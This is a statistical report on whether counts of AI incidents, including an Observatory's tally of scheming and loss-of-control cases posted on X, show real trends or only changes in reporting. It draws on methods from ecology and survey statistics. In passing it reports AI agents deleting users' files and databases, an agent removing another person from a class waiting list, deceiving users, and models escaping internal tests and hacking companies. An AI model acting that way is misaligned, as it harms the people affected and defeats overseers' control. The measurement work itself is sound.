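To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model did well on this small set of chosen examples, but its error rate in the full collection is uncertain. Only one post in 200 passed, so if the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, about half of the 895 that passed would be false positives.

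But false alarms at a constant rate would make a steep rise in incidents look smaller rather than explain it, because they grow only as fast as the number of screened posts. If one screened post in 1,000 had produced a false incident, about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month would be false, compared with 53 of the 319 in the last. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold.

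### Comparing incidents with posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two larger groups of posts. The first and last "months" each cover 32 days:

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

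The number of incidents per screened post is essentially the ecologists' share of records. It rose from 2.1 to 6.0 per 1,000, a factor of 2.9. If the proportion hadn't changed, the last month would have had about 111 incidents instead of 319. Relative to negative posts about AI, incidents rose by a factor of 3.9.

The comparison corrects well for anything that affects all these posts equally, such as growth in the number of people on X. The same model scored every post, so a change of classifier can't have caused the rise, as it could have in the OECD's monitor. The increase in incidents is also far too large to be due to chance.

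Dividing by the number of posts assumes that the recording probability grows exactly in proportion to them. It may not. The next table shows the estimated growth in true incidents under other assumptions, treating each group of posts as a measure of attention:

| If the recording probability grows with | Estimate from screened posts | Estimate from negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (it stays constant) | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |
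| the square root of attention | × 3.7 | × 4.4 |
| attention | × 2.9 | × 3.9 |
| the square of attention | × 1.7 | × 3.0 |

For reporting to explain the whole rise, the probability that an incident is recorded would have to grow with nearly the cube of the number of screened posts. This seems unlikely if people only posted more about AI misbehaving, but more plausible if they also changed what they posted.

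### When the proxy corrects too much

Some posts in the baseline exist because incidents happened. A person whose agent deletes a folder may post about it, and others may reply with their own complaints. Dividing by a baseline that includes these posts removes part of the real rise.

Suppose 10,000 posts a month have nothing to do with any particular incident, and each incident prompts another 20. If incidents rise from 100 to 300 a month, posts rise from 12,000 to 16,000. Incidents have tripled, but dividing by the growth in posts gives a corrected estimate of 3 / 1.33 = 2.25. If every post were a response to an incident, posts would triple too, and the correction would remove the entire increase.

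The 895 credible posts are too few of the 183,420 to distort the baseline much by themselves. But the baseline also includes posts from people who had a similar experience without good evidence of it, and from people commenting on someone else's experience. Nobody has measured how many of these there are. The broader group of negative posts about AI should have less of this problem, but it is also less closely related to how readily people report scheming.

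### When the proxy corrects too little

The opposite error occurs if people become more likely to provide good evidence. The number of screened posts can't reflect this change, because a vague complaint and a detailed transcript each count as one post, even though only the transcript is likely to be recorded as an incident.

A small change in what people post could account for all the growth beyond the baseline. The gap between 2.1 and 6.0 incidents per 1,000 screened posts is about four, so it would be enough if four more posters in every 1,000 had started to include a clear screenshot of something that was already happening to them. The count is also sensitive to small improvements in evidence, because 516 of the 698 incidents (74 per cent) scored exactly 5, the lowest qualifying score. Many of them might have scored 4 with a less complete screenshot.

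Evidence may have improved because coding agents write out the commands they run, so a developer can take a screenshot when an agent deletes a database. A chatbot that misleads someone in conversation leaves more ambiguous evidence. As people moved from chatbots to agents, a larger share of misbehaviour may have become easy to document. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their result could reflect more reporting of high-quality evidence. They could test this by having people rate the clarity of screenshots in a sample of posts from each month, separately from how badly the AI behaved.

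### More agents or worse agents

Even a perfect correction for reporting wouldn't separate growth in exposure from growth in the harm rate. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models better suited to agents during the five months of the study. If people ran three times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, a 2.9-fold rise in incidents would mean each session was about as safe as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't reliably track changes in AI models' propensity to scheme, partly because they don't know how many interactions there were.

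Dividing by the baseline of complaints about AI unintentionally corrects for some of the growth in use, because complaints increase as more people use AI. But the baseline covers AI of every kind, and the use of agents probably grew much faster than the use of AI in general. The corrected figure therefore measures neither the growth in actual incidents nor the growth in incidents per use.

It also describes a narrow group of people. X has many technology professionals, and according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers posted most of the cases the Observatory recorded in 2026. If agents are spreading fastest among developers, incidents are growing fastest where the Observatory's coverage is best, and its count will overstate the growth for AI users as a whole. Confidentiality prevents many developers from posting screenshots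 from work, so the Observatory also misses incidents within this group.

The comparison makes it likely that developers on X ran into more scheming-related behaviour in early 2026 than in late 2025, but it gives little reason to think that a typical agent had become more likely to scheme.

A proxy closer to Frescalo's benchmark species might do better. The Observatory could count posts in which a coding agent made an ordinary mistake, such as breaking a program it was supposed to fix, and divide the number of scheming posts by that count. The same developers would post the same kinds of screenshots in both cases, and more use of agents would produce more ordinary mistakes, so the ratio would correct for much of the growth in both reporting and use. Scheming would have little direct effect on the benchmark. However, ordinary mistakes would have to stay equally common per session. If agents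 made fewer of them as they improved, scheming would seem to increase even if it hadn't.

### The summer 2026 figures

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, 93.67 per cent more than in June, according to Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That implies about 158 in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) also reports that incidents almost doubled. Eastern Eye describes a recent case in which an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place.

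None of these three accounts compares the rise with the number of posts about AI, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues made that comparison for the winter. The doubling is therefore a raw count, and it is weaker evidence about the underlying trend than the earlier 4.9-fold rise.

July also averaged no more incidents a day than the end of the winter study, with 9.9 (306 in total) compared with 10.0 between 9 February and 12 March. July could still have the most incidents of any calendar month, because the winter period covers parts of two months. But if the Observatory's method stayed the same, incidents had at most returned to their earlier level after a dip.

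June's count also looks unusually low against the yearly total. Daily News reports 1,664 incidents by August, and The News International reports that the Observatory recorded more than 1,600 in 2026. If all 1,664 happened between January and July, January to May averaged 240 a month. June would then have been a third below that average, and July about a quarter above it.

Press attention may have contributed to July's increase. News broke that month that AI models had escaped from internal tests and hacked other companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. Developers who had read about this might have been quicker to recognise and post about misbehaviour in their own agents. The news would also have prompted many posts from people with no incident of their own, so a correction based on the total number of posts could have overcorrected.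 In a daily series, a jump immediately after the news followed by a gradual decline would suggest that attention contributed, while a rise that began before the news would need another explanation.

The Observatory also says that a growing proportion of incidents involve more severe deception or conflict with users' intentions. Changes in the total amount of posting affect a proportion less than they affect a count. But the proportion would still rise if people lost interest in posting minor cases, as journalists seem to have done with familiar kinds of AI failure.

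### Shares of news coverage

The OECD compares types of harm in its news monitor by their share of coverage. Its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage and some a declining share, while others come and go.

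Shares are useful for this because they cancel any change in recording that affects every theme equally. If newspapers cover twice as many AI incidents of every kind, all the counts double and the shares don't move. But shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so one theme's growth pushes the others down. In this invented example, every theme has more entries in the second year:

| Theme | Entries in year 1 | Share | Entries in year 2 | Share | Change in entries |
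|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | 300 | 30% | 1,500 | 50% | +400% |
| Privacy | 200 | 20% | 300 | 10% | +50% |
| All others | 500 | 50% | 1,200 | 40% | +140% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 100% | +200% |

Privacy's share halves even though its entries rise by half. If the recording probability was the same in both years, true privacy incidents also rose by half. If the recording probability tripled for every theme, the 300 entries in the second year represent as many true incidents as 100 would have in the first, so privacy incidents fell by half. The shares are identical in both cases and show only that privacy incidents grew more slowly than the average for all themes. Even this depends on journalists' interest changing equally for each theme. If journalists began covering deepfakes more, synthetic media's share would rise and privacy's would fall, even if neither kind of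 harm had changed.

The OECD's finding that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news needs similar caution. The fall would suggest that true incidents had declined only if the amount of AI news were a good proxy for the effort spent looking for them. But AI news also includes product launches, investments and share prices, and journalists covering these aren't usually looking for harm. Suppose incidents rise from 50 to 100 a month while AI news events rise from 1,000 to 2,500, mostly because of business stories. The share of incidents falls from 5 to 4 per cent even though their number has doubled.

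## Can overlap between databases show how many incidents were missed?

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake using a method called *capture–recapture*. Suppose they catch 200 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 150 fish, of which 60 are marked. Marked fish make up 40 per cent of the second catch, so they probably make up about 40 per cent of all the fish in the lake, which implies a total of about 500. Unlike an effort proxy, this method doesn't require a measure of how hard people looked.

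Two incident databases can serve as the two catches. If list A has *A* incidents, list B has *B*, and *m* incidents are on both, then

estimated total = *A* × *B* / *m*

Epidemiologists use the same approach to estimate how many cases a disease registry has missed. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites applications to cancer, tuberculosis and HIV.

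### Two lists over two years

In this invented example, both databases grow by half between one year and the next:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents on list A | 200 | 300 |
| Incidents on list B | 150 | 225 |
| Incidents on both | 60 | 135 |
| Distinct recorded incidents | 290 | 390 |
| Estimated total | 500 | 500 |
| Estimated number missing from both | 210 | 110 |

Recorded incidents rise by 34 per cent, but the estimated total stays at 500, so the whole rise comes from better recording. List A contains 40 per cent of list B's incidents in the first year (60 of 150) and 60 per cent in the second (135 of 225). These percentages estimate the probability that list A records an incident. That probability rises by half, and so does the number of incidents on list A.

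The overlap is partly a matter of luck, especially when it is small. If lists of 12 and 10 incidents have one in common, the estimated total is 120, but a second shared incident would halve it to 60. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction reduces these problems:

estimated total = (*A* + 1) × (*B* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the two short lists, it gives about 71 incidents if they share one and 47 if they share two. For the larger lists in the table, it gives 497 in the first year (95 per cent confidence interval 417 to 576) and 499 in the second (460 to 538), close to the original estimates. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 16 per cent fall in true incidents to a 20 per cent rise.

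### Matching incidents

The calculation works only if the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same incident. Suppose the analyst's software misses 12 of the 60 matches in the first year. The estimate for that year is then 200 × 150 / 48 = 625. If better software finds all 135 matches in the second year, the estimate for that year is 500, and incidents seem to have fallen by 20 per cent.

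*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the effect of matching errors in a setting where the true total was known. AI agents worked through queues of tickets while a separate program counted everything they did. Theodoro then deleted entries from three logs of the agents' actions and used the overlap between the remaining entries to estimate the total. When entries were matched by exact identifiers, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time. When they were matched by what each action had done, different actions with the same effect looked like a single action, and this figure fell to 89 per cent for tickets about customers and orders and 40 per cent for tickets about infrastructure.

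Two scams that use a deepfake of the same celebrity could also be mistaken for one incident. To combine AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then grouped similar summaries dated within 45 days of each other and had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. This caution is sensible when building a list, but in capture–recapture it would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too large.

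Inconsistent dates make matching harder. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began, the date in the database was a median of 117 days later. If one database uses the date of the event and another uses the date of a news story, a search limited to a 45-day window can easily miss the match. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds which existing AIID incident a new report probably belongs to. Similar software could suggest matches between databases for a person to check.

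Some entries in one database have no single counterpart in another. Paeth and colleagues describe how editors can reasonably treat the same scandal as one incident or many, so one AIID entry might correspond to a dozen elsewhere.

### Counting the same set of incidents

Both lists must also draw on the same fixed set of incidents, which statisticians call a *closed population*. In a lake, this means that no fish arrive or leave between catches. The incidents of a past year can't change, but databases may assign the same incident to different years. AIID could date a crash to December 2025 while AIM dates it to January 2026. Analysts should therefore match entries across all years before sorting them by year.

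Differences in definition can also inflate the estimate. If list A had an extra 50 near misses in the first year, which list B doesn't accept, the overlap would stay at 60 but the estimate would rise from 500 to 250 × 150 / 60 = 625. AIID includes near harms, but AIM's incident category doesn't. Agarwal and Nene note that AIAAIC also accepts controversies about AI. Analysts would have to reduce all three databases to events that meet one definition and remove duplicates within each. If list B had 50 duplicates of its own incidents, the estimate would rise from 500 to 200 × 200 / 60 = 667.

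### Lists that share their news sources

Capture–recapture also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. AIID and AIM almost certainly violate this assumption because both draw most of their incidents from the news. Both are therefore likely to include a crash that many newspapers cover and to miss one that no newspaper covers.

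Let *θ* be the size of the overlap relative to what it would be if the lists were independent. Then

estimated total = true total / *θ*

Suppose there are 500 incidents, with 200 on one list and 150 on the other. Independent lists would share about 60. If they share 90 because they draw on common sources, *θ* is 1.5 and the estimate is 333, which is a third too low.

If *θ* is the same in both years, the error cancels out of the trend, as a constant recording probability does within one stratum. A change in *θ* creates a false trend:

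| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 500 | 500 |
| Incidents on list A | 200 | 200 |
| Incidents on list B | 150 | 150 |
| Incidents on both | 90 | 72 |
| *θ* | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Distinct recorded incidents | 260 | 278 |
| Estimated total | 333 | 417 |

The estimated total rises by 25 per cent although only the overlap has changed. The recorded count rises by 7 per cent, so in this case the correction is more misleading than the raw data.

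Such a change is quite possible. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents to AIM, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. This would make AIM less dependent on the news and probably reduce its *θ* with AIID, so a capture–recapture estimate could rise even if the number of incidents hadn't. If AIID's volunteers started to look for cases in AIM, *θ* would increase and the estimate would fall.

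Databases can be dependent even if their editors never use the same article. Suppose 100 incidents are famous and 400 are obscure, and each of two databases independently records 80 per cent of the famous ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Each database then has 120 incidents, and they share 68 (64 famous and 4 obscure). The estimated total is 120 × 120 / 68 ≈ 212, less than half of the true total of 500. This error would disappear if one of the databases gave every incident an equal chance of being recorded, but no database based on news does.

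Analysing the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 100 famous incidents and 400 obscure ones. But the estimate of 400 depends on only four shared incidents. With two it would be 800, and with six it would be 267. Analysts also have to know what makes an incident easy to record before they can separate the groups.

### Incidents that could never reach either list

The method can't estimate the number of incidents that had no chance of being recorded. If a company's AI agents damage its internal files and nobody outside finds out, *A*, *B* and *m* don't change, so the estimate would be the same whether there were 300 such incidents or 3,000.

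The cases of self-harm involving American chatbot users show how much this could leave out. Mengesha and colleagues found six cases for 2025 in AIID and three in AIM. Chapman's formula would give a total of six if all three AIM cases were also in AIID, and only 27 if the databases had no cases in common. Comparing two sets of news stories can't account for conversations that stayed private, which probably include most of the 4 million that Mengesha and colleagues estimated had gone badly.

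### A third list

A third list can reveal dependence between the other two, provided that it comes from a different kind of source. Suppose lists A and B are the news-based databases with 90 incidents in common, and list C consists of insurance claims. To keep the example simple, assume that C contains 20 per cent of all incidents, whether or not they made the news:

| | On list C | Not on list C |
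|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 18 | 72 |
| On A only | 22 | 88 |
| On B only | 12 | 48 |
| On neither A nor B | 48 | unknown |

Lists A and B alone give an estimate of 333 incidents. A and C share 40 incidents, which gives 200 × 100 / 40 = 500, and B and C share 30, which gives 150 × 100 / 30 = 500. The disagreement suggests that A and B are dependent.

A *log-linear model* uses all seven known numbers at once. It treats the logarithm of the expected number in each cell of the table as a sum:

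log(expected number) = *u* + *u*(A) + *u*(B) + *u*(C) + *u*(AB) + *u*(AC) + *u*(BC)

The terms *u*(A), *u*(B) and *u*(C) apply when an incident is on that list. The others apply when it is on both lists of a pair, and they represent dependence between those lists. Solving for the unknown cell gives

(18 × 88 × 48 × 48) / (72 × 22 × 12) = 192

Adding these 192 incidents to the 308 recorded ones gives the correct total of 500. The calculation works because list C includes 48 incidents that both A and B missed. List C shows how A and B are related among the incidents it contains, and the model assumes that they are related in the same way among all the others.

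Analysts can't test this assumption with the data, because a term for dependence among all three lists would be an eighth unknown, and there are only seven numbers. A fourth list would let them estimate dependence among any three lists, but they would then have to assume that there was no extra dependence among all four.

Adding another news-based list, such as AIAAIC, could make matters worse. In the example with 100 famous and 400 obscure incidents, two lists gave an estimate of 212, far below the true total of 500. With a third list of the same kind, the log-linear model gives about 735, which is far too high.

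Theodoro's final experiment shows how much the type of source matters. It used two logs of AI agents' actions, both sent through software relays, and a record of the changes the agents left behind. In the main test, Theodoro shut down and restarted both relays together, so the two logs tended to lose entries at the same time. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when the record of changes was included, but in only 10 with the two logs alone. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of data problems. If these count as failures, the success rate with all three sources is 90 per cent, too low to show that the method met its target.

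AIID and AIM resemble the two logs because both miss an incident when journalists don't report it. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost entries 20 per cent more often for actions that left no trace in the record of changes. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95 to 19 per cent, but the intervals barely widened, so an analyst might not notice such an error.

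One response is to report a range instead of a single figure. In the first two-year example, the estimate was 500 in both years. If *θ* could be anywhere between 1 and 1.5 in each year, each year's true total could be between 500 and 750, and the change between the years could be anything from a 33 per cent fall to a 50 per cent rise.

### Why independent lists are scarce

Companies are well placed to keep an independent list, but they have legal reasons not to. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a written account of harm can become evidence against the company that wrote it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 further lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor, who founded AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident records, but after eight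 years they largely have not. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which could serve the same purpose if they shared them.

Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies to report collisions during testing whether or not a journalist hears of them. If the state's list had 120 collisions and AIID had 12 of them, AIID's recording probability for such collisions would be about 10 per cent. Repeating the calculation each year would show whether that probability was changing. The estimate would hold even if the state's list were incomplete, as long as the missing collisions were as likely as the listed ones to be in AIID. This is doubtful for minor collisions, which both lists are more likely to miss.

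### The overlap between AIID and AIM

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incident databases, or even a count of the incidents that appear in both AIID and AIM. Theodoro cites attempts to use the method on AI security audits and on errors in labelled data. For the labelling errors, the intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

Several studies have combined the databases, but in ways that hide the overlap. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, pooled 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM without removing incidents that appeared in more than one. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* removed duplicates from its collection of incidents involving children, but capture–recapture depends on the number of duplicates between databases. Of the 9,001 incidents on Allmendinger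 and colleagues' merged list, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM, but there is no figure for how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM.

The answer would make a large difference. This table uses the spring 2026 totals of 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in AIM:

| Share of AIID's incidents also in AIM | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11,500 |
| 50% | 18,400 |
| 20% | 46,100 |

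None of these would be a credible estimate of all AI incidents, even if the share were known. AIM's duplicates would make the total too high, and the databases' shared news sources would make it too low.

The documentation for *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset that draws on several databases, mentions an official file linking AIID's incidents to AIM's. Counting those links may be a quick way to get a first figure for the overlap, but the figure would be too low if the file is incomplete. Analysts could check for missing links by searching AIM by hand for a few hundred AIID incidents.

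### Repeated visits to the same place

*Occupancy–detection models* apply similar reasoning to places instead of individual animals. An ecologist who visits a heath once and finds no vipers can't tell whether there are none or they were hiding. Let *p* now be the chance of finding vipers on one visit to a heath where they live. The chance of missing them on all *K* visits is (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 0.4, the chance of missing them is 60 per cent for one visit, 22 per cent for three and just under 5 per cent for six.

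If *ψ* is the proportion of heaths that have vipers, the chance that a heath has no sightings after *K* visits is

(1 − *ψ*) + *ψ* × (1 − *p*)^*K*

The first part covers heaths without vipers and the second covers heaths where the ecologist missed them. Heaths with a sighting on some visits but not others show how often ecologists miss vipers that are there, which allows the model to separate the two. In this example, ecologists visit the same 100 heaths twice a year:

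| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vipers found on both visits | 8 | 32 |
| Vipers found on one visit | 24 | 16 |
| Vipers never found | 68 | 52 |
| Heaths with a sighting | 32 | 48 |
| Estimated *p* | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Estimated heaths with vipers | 50 | 50 |

The number of heaths with a sighting rises by half, from 32 to 48, but only because the ecologists became better at finding vipers. In the first year, they found vipers on 20 heaths in each round of visits, with 8 heaths common to both rounds, so the estimated number of heaths with vipers is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50. In the second year, they found vipers on 40 heaths in each round, with 32 in common, so the estimate is still 40 × 40 / 32 = 50.

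This kind of model performed best in Isaac and colleagues' simulations. Kéry, Royle and colleagues (2010), in *Site-Occupancy Distribution Modeling to Correct Population-Trend Estimates Derived from Opportunistic Observations*, applied it to volunteers' records of four Swiss birds, including the kingfisher. They found that the chance of detecting the birds varied over the years, so a trend based on the uncorrected records would have mixed changes in how widespread the birds were with changes in detection.

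These models can fail when detection varies between places for reasons the analyst can't observe. Suppose vipers live on 200 heaths. A visit has an 80 per cent chance of finding them on half the heaths and a 10 per cent chance on the other half. Two rounds of visits each find vipers on 90 heaths, with 65 in common. The estimate is then 90 × 90 / 65 ≈ 125, which wrongly counts as empty many of the heaths where vipers are hard to find.

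Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, showed that this can happen when a species is easier to find where it is more abundant. The bias can be about as large as the bias from ignoring detection, and the data may not reveal it. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues replied in 2014 that ignoring detection is still dangerous, because the result mixes where a species lives with how easy it is to find. In the example above, the estimate of 125 is too low but still closer to the true number than the count of 115 heaths with a sighting.

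### Independent searches for AI incidents

For AI, a "place" could be a combination of one country, language and month, and a "visit" would be one search for a particular type of incident. For example, three researchers could each search Brazil's Portuguese-language news from March for wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. They would have to log searches that found nothing and work without seeing one another's results. They should search at about the same time, so that later searches can't find articles published after the earlier ones.

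The searches would also have to use different methods. Running the same keywords through the same archive twice would return the same articles and make detection look perfect. One researcher could use keywords, another could read local newspapers, and a third could use a language model to search for descriptions of the event that don't mention AI.

An occupancy model would estimate the proportion of months with at least one incident. This could be useful for rare incidents or small countries, but a large country might have incidents every month, and the model wouldn't distinguish a month with one incident from a month with fifty. In that case, analysts could match the individual incidents that the researchers found and use capture–recapture to estimate how many incidents none of them found.

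The researchers could find only published incidents, however many searches they made. If the press covered 10 per cent of all incidents and the researchers found 90 per cent of those, they would have found 9 per cent of the total. If press coverage then rose to 15 per cent and the true number of incidents stayed the same, the estimated number would still rise by half, even after a perfect correction for missed articles.

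## Can reweighting or random sampling make up for thinly covered regions?

Suppose region A has 400 million AI users and 240 recorded incidents, while region B has 600 million users and 3 recorded incidents. Region A then has 0.6 recorded incidents per million users and region B has 0.005, a 120-fold difference. A gap this large probably means that most of region B's incidents never reach the database, though AI might also be safer there. Survey statisticians have standard ways to compensate for groups that a sample covers thinly, but these methods require information that an incident database doesn't contain.

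### Weighting by users

*Post-stratification* corrects a sample whose mix of groups differs from the population's. Analysts divide the sample into strata and give each person in stratum *j* a weight of *N*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ, the stratum's population divided by its sample size. Suppose an online questionnaire reaches 800 AI users in region A, of whom 10 per cent report some harm, and 200 in region B, of whom 20 per cent do. The raw average is 12 per cent. If region B has 60 per cent of all users, the weighted average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 per cent.

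This works if the people who answered in each region resemble those who didn't, and if the answers include people who came to no harm, which are needed to calculate a rate for each region. An incident database contains only incidents. Weighting its two regional rates by users gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.243 incidents per million users, or 243 incidents for a billion users, which is the recorded count again. The weights account for region B's size but don't correct its implausibly low rate.

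The Living Planet Index's species weights are a correction of this type. They changed the index's decline from 20 to 58 per cent by giving poorly monitored groups their proper share of the total, but they can't make the few monitored species in a group typical of the rest. McRae and colleagues, who work on the index, call the weighting "not a perfect solution".

### Weighting by recording probability

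*Inverse-probability weighting* does allow for missing incidents. If an incident has a probability *p* of reaching the database, each recorded incident counts as 1 / *p* incidents. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent in region A and 1 per cent in region B. Each of A's incidents then counts as 5 and each of B's as 100:

240 × 5 + 3 × 100 = 1,200 + 300 = 1,500

The estimate of 300 for region B depends on only three incidents. If incidents reach the database independently, the 95 per cent Poisson interval runs from about 60 to 880, and that is before any doubt about the 1 per cent:

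| Recording probability in region B | Estimated incidents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 | 120 to 1,750 |
| 1% | 300 | 60 to 880 |
| 2% | 150 | 30 to 440 |

Estimating a trend is even harder. If region B has six recorded incidents the following year, the estimate doubles to 600, but if the recording probability has also doubled, the estimate should stay at 300. Even with a constant recording probability, counts of three and six are compatible with anything from a fall of more than half to a twelvefold rise. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, warns that these weights are extremely sensitive to error, because a slight mistake about a small probability produces a huge weight. Meng adds that when nobody planned the sample, analysts never know the exact probabilities.

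Knowing the average recording probability also isn't enough to describe the missing incidents. Suppose region B had 10 car crashes, of which the press reported 3, and 290 harmful chatbot conversations, of which it reported none. The average recording probability is 3 / 300, or 1 per cent, so weighting gives the correct total of 300 but counts them all as car crashes. Weighting could get the mix right only if recorded incidents resembled unrecorded ones within the region, or if the analyst had a separate probability for each type. Even separate probabilities wouldn't recover the chatbot conversations, because no weight can turn zero records into 290.

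Statisticians often use *multilevel models* to stabilise estimates for strata with little data, pulling them towards the estimates for larger groups. This would make region B's figure less erratic. But if region B's count is low because nobody records its incidents, using region A's rate as a guide means assuming that the two regions are alike.

Whether weighting can work depends on why records are missing. Bowler, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, distinguish three situations. If a volunteer retires and a site goes unvisited, the gap has nothing to do with the wildlife there, so it makes estimates less precise but not biased. If volunteers avoid remote places and remote places have different wildlife, analysts can correct the bias by adjusting for remoteness. If volunteers stay away because the animals have gone, or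 for a reason nobody has measured, adjustment leaves some bias.

AI incidents probably have gaps of all three kinds. A database might lack cases from a country because no editor reads its language, but analysts can look up which languages the editors read and adjust for that. If companies settle their most embarrassing cases confidentially, though, incidents go missing because of what happened in them. Bowler and colleagues point out that tests on the available data can only partly distinguish these situations, because the answer depends on the missing values.

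### Why a bigger database may not be more accurate

Meng derived an exact formula for the error in the average of any sample, random or not:

sample average − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The first term, *ρ*, is the correlation between the outcome and being in the sample. If incidents that injure people are more likely than others to enter a database, *ρ* is positive for injuries and the database overstates the share of incidents that cause injuries. The formula applies to averages and shares, not to the total number of incidents.

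Suppose there are 10,000 AI incidents, and 10 per cent of them injure someone. A database records 1,000 of them, and 30 per cent of those injure someone, so its error is 20 percentage points. Since *f* is 0.1, the middle term is √(0.9 / 0.1) = 3. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so *ρ* is 0.20 / (3 × 0.3) = 0.22.

Meng also calculates an *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would typically be as accurate:

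effective size ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²)

The 1,000 incidents in this database give no better an estimate of the share of injuries than about two incidents picked at random would.

Collecting more data of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If *ρ* is 0.05, a sample of 10 per cent of a large population is about as accurate as a random sample of 44, and a sample of half the population is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. These figures hold whether the population is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Meng used a survey from the 2016 US election to estimate that the correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it was only −0.005. At that correlation, even 2.3 million responses, from 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

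The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect this loss. It narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the formula to the 2024 US election. It shows that if *f* and *ρ* stay the same, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. An estimate from a sample four times as large would be twice as many standard errors from the truth.

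*We need to talk about nonprobability samples* (Boyd, Powney and Pescott, 2023) applied the formula to wildlife monitoring. Volunteers had recorded plants in 19,419 of Great Britain's 229,772 one-kilometre squares, and found common heather in 21.3 per cent of them. Satellite maps and other surveys put the true figure at 29.9 per cent. The correlation between whether a square was sampled and whether it had heather was just −0.058, but it reduced the effective sample size to 28. Boyd and colleagues then simulated 1,000 random samples of 28 squares and 1,000 samples as large and as biased as the volunteers'. The 95 per cent confidence intervals included the true figure for 94.4 per cent of the small random samples and for none of the large biased ones.

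They could calculate the correlation only because they knew where heather really grew. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that nobody can estimate this correlation from the sample alone. For AI incidents, an analyst could try a range of plausible correlations and see how much the result changes.

### Errors that change over time

A bias that stays the same over time can cancel out of a trend, just as a constant recording probability can. This was part of the dispute over a US survey of COVID-19 vaccination, which had 250,000 responses a week but could be as inaccurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replied that Meng's correlation ignores other kinds of survey error and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

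*How to reduce sampling error in species population monitoring* (Boyd, Jarvis and Meng, 2026) has since extended the formula to trends. It shows that the error in a species' estimated growth depends on how the relative error differs between the two periods.

Better coverage can create a false trend even when *ρ* doesn't change. In the example of 10,000 incidents, suppose the database's coverage rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The middle term of Meng's formula falls from 3 to 2, so the error falls from 20 to about 13 percentage points. The recorded share of incidents that injure someone then drops from 30 to about 23 per cent, though the true share stays at 10 per cent.

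Boyd, Stewart and Pescott (2024), in *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, tested whether reweighting can correct a biased trend, again with heather. Volunteers covered 43 per cent of the squares between 1987 and 1999 and 62 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and the correlation between a square being sampled and having heather shrank from −0.115 to −0.057. The true share of squares with heather fell by 4.7 percentage points. With a standard deviation of about 0.46, Meng's formula gives an error of roughly −6 points in the first period and −2 in the second. The unadjusted records would therefore have hidden most of the decline.

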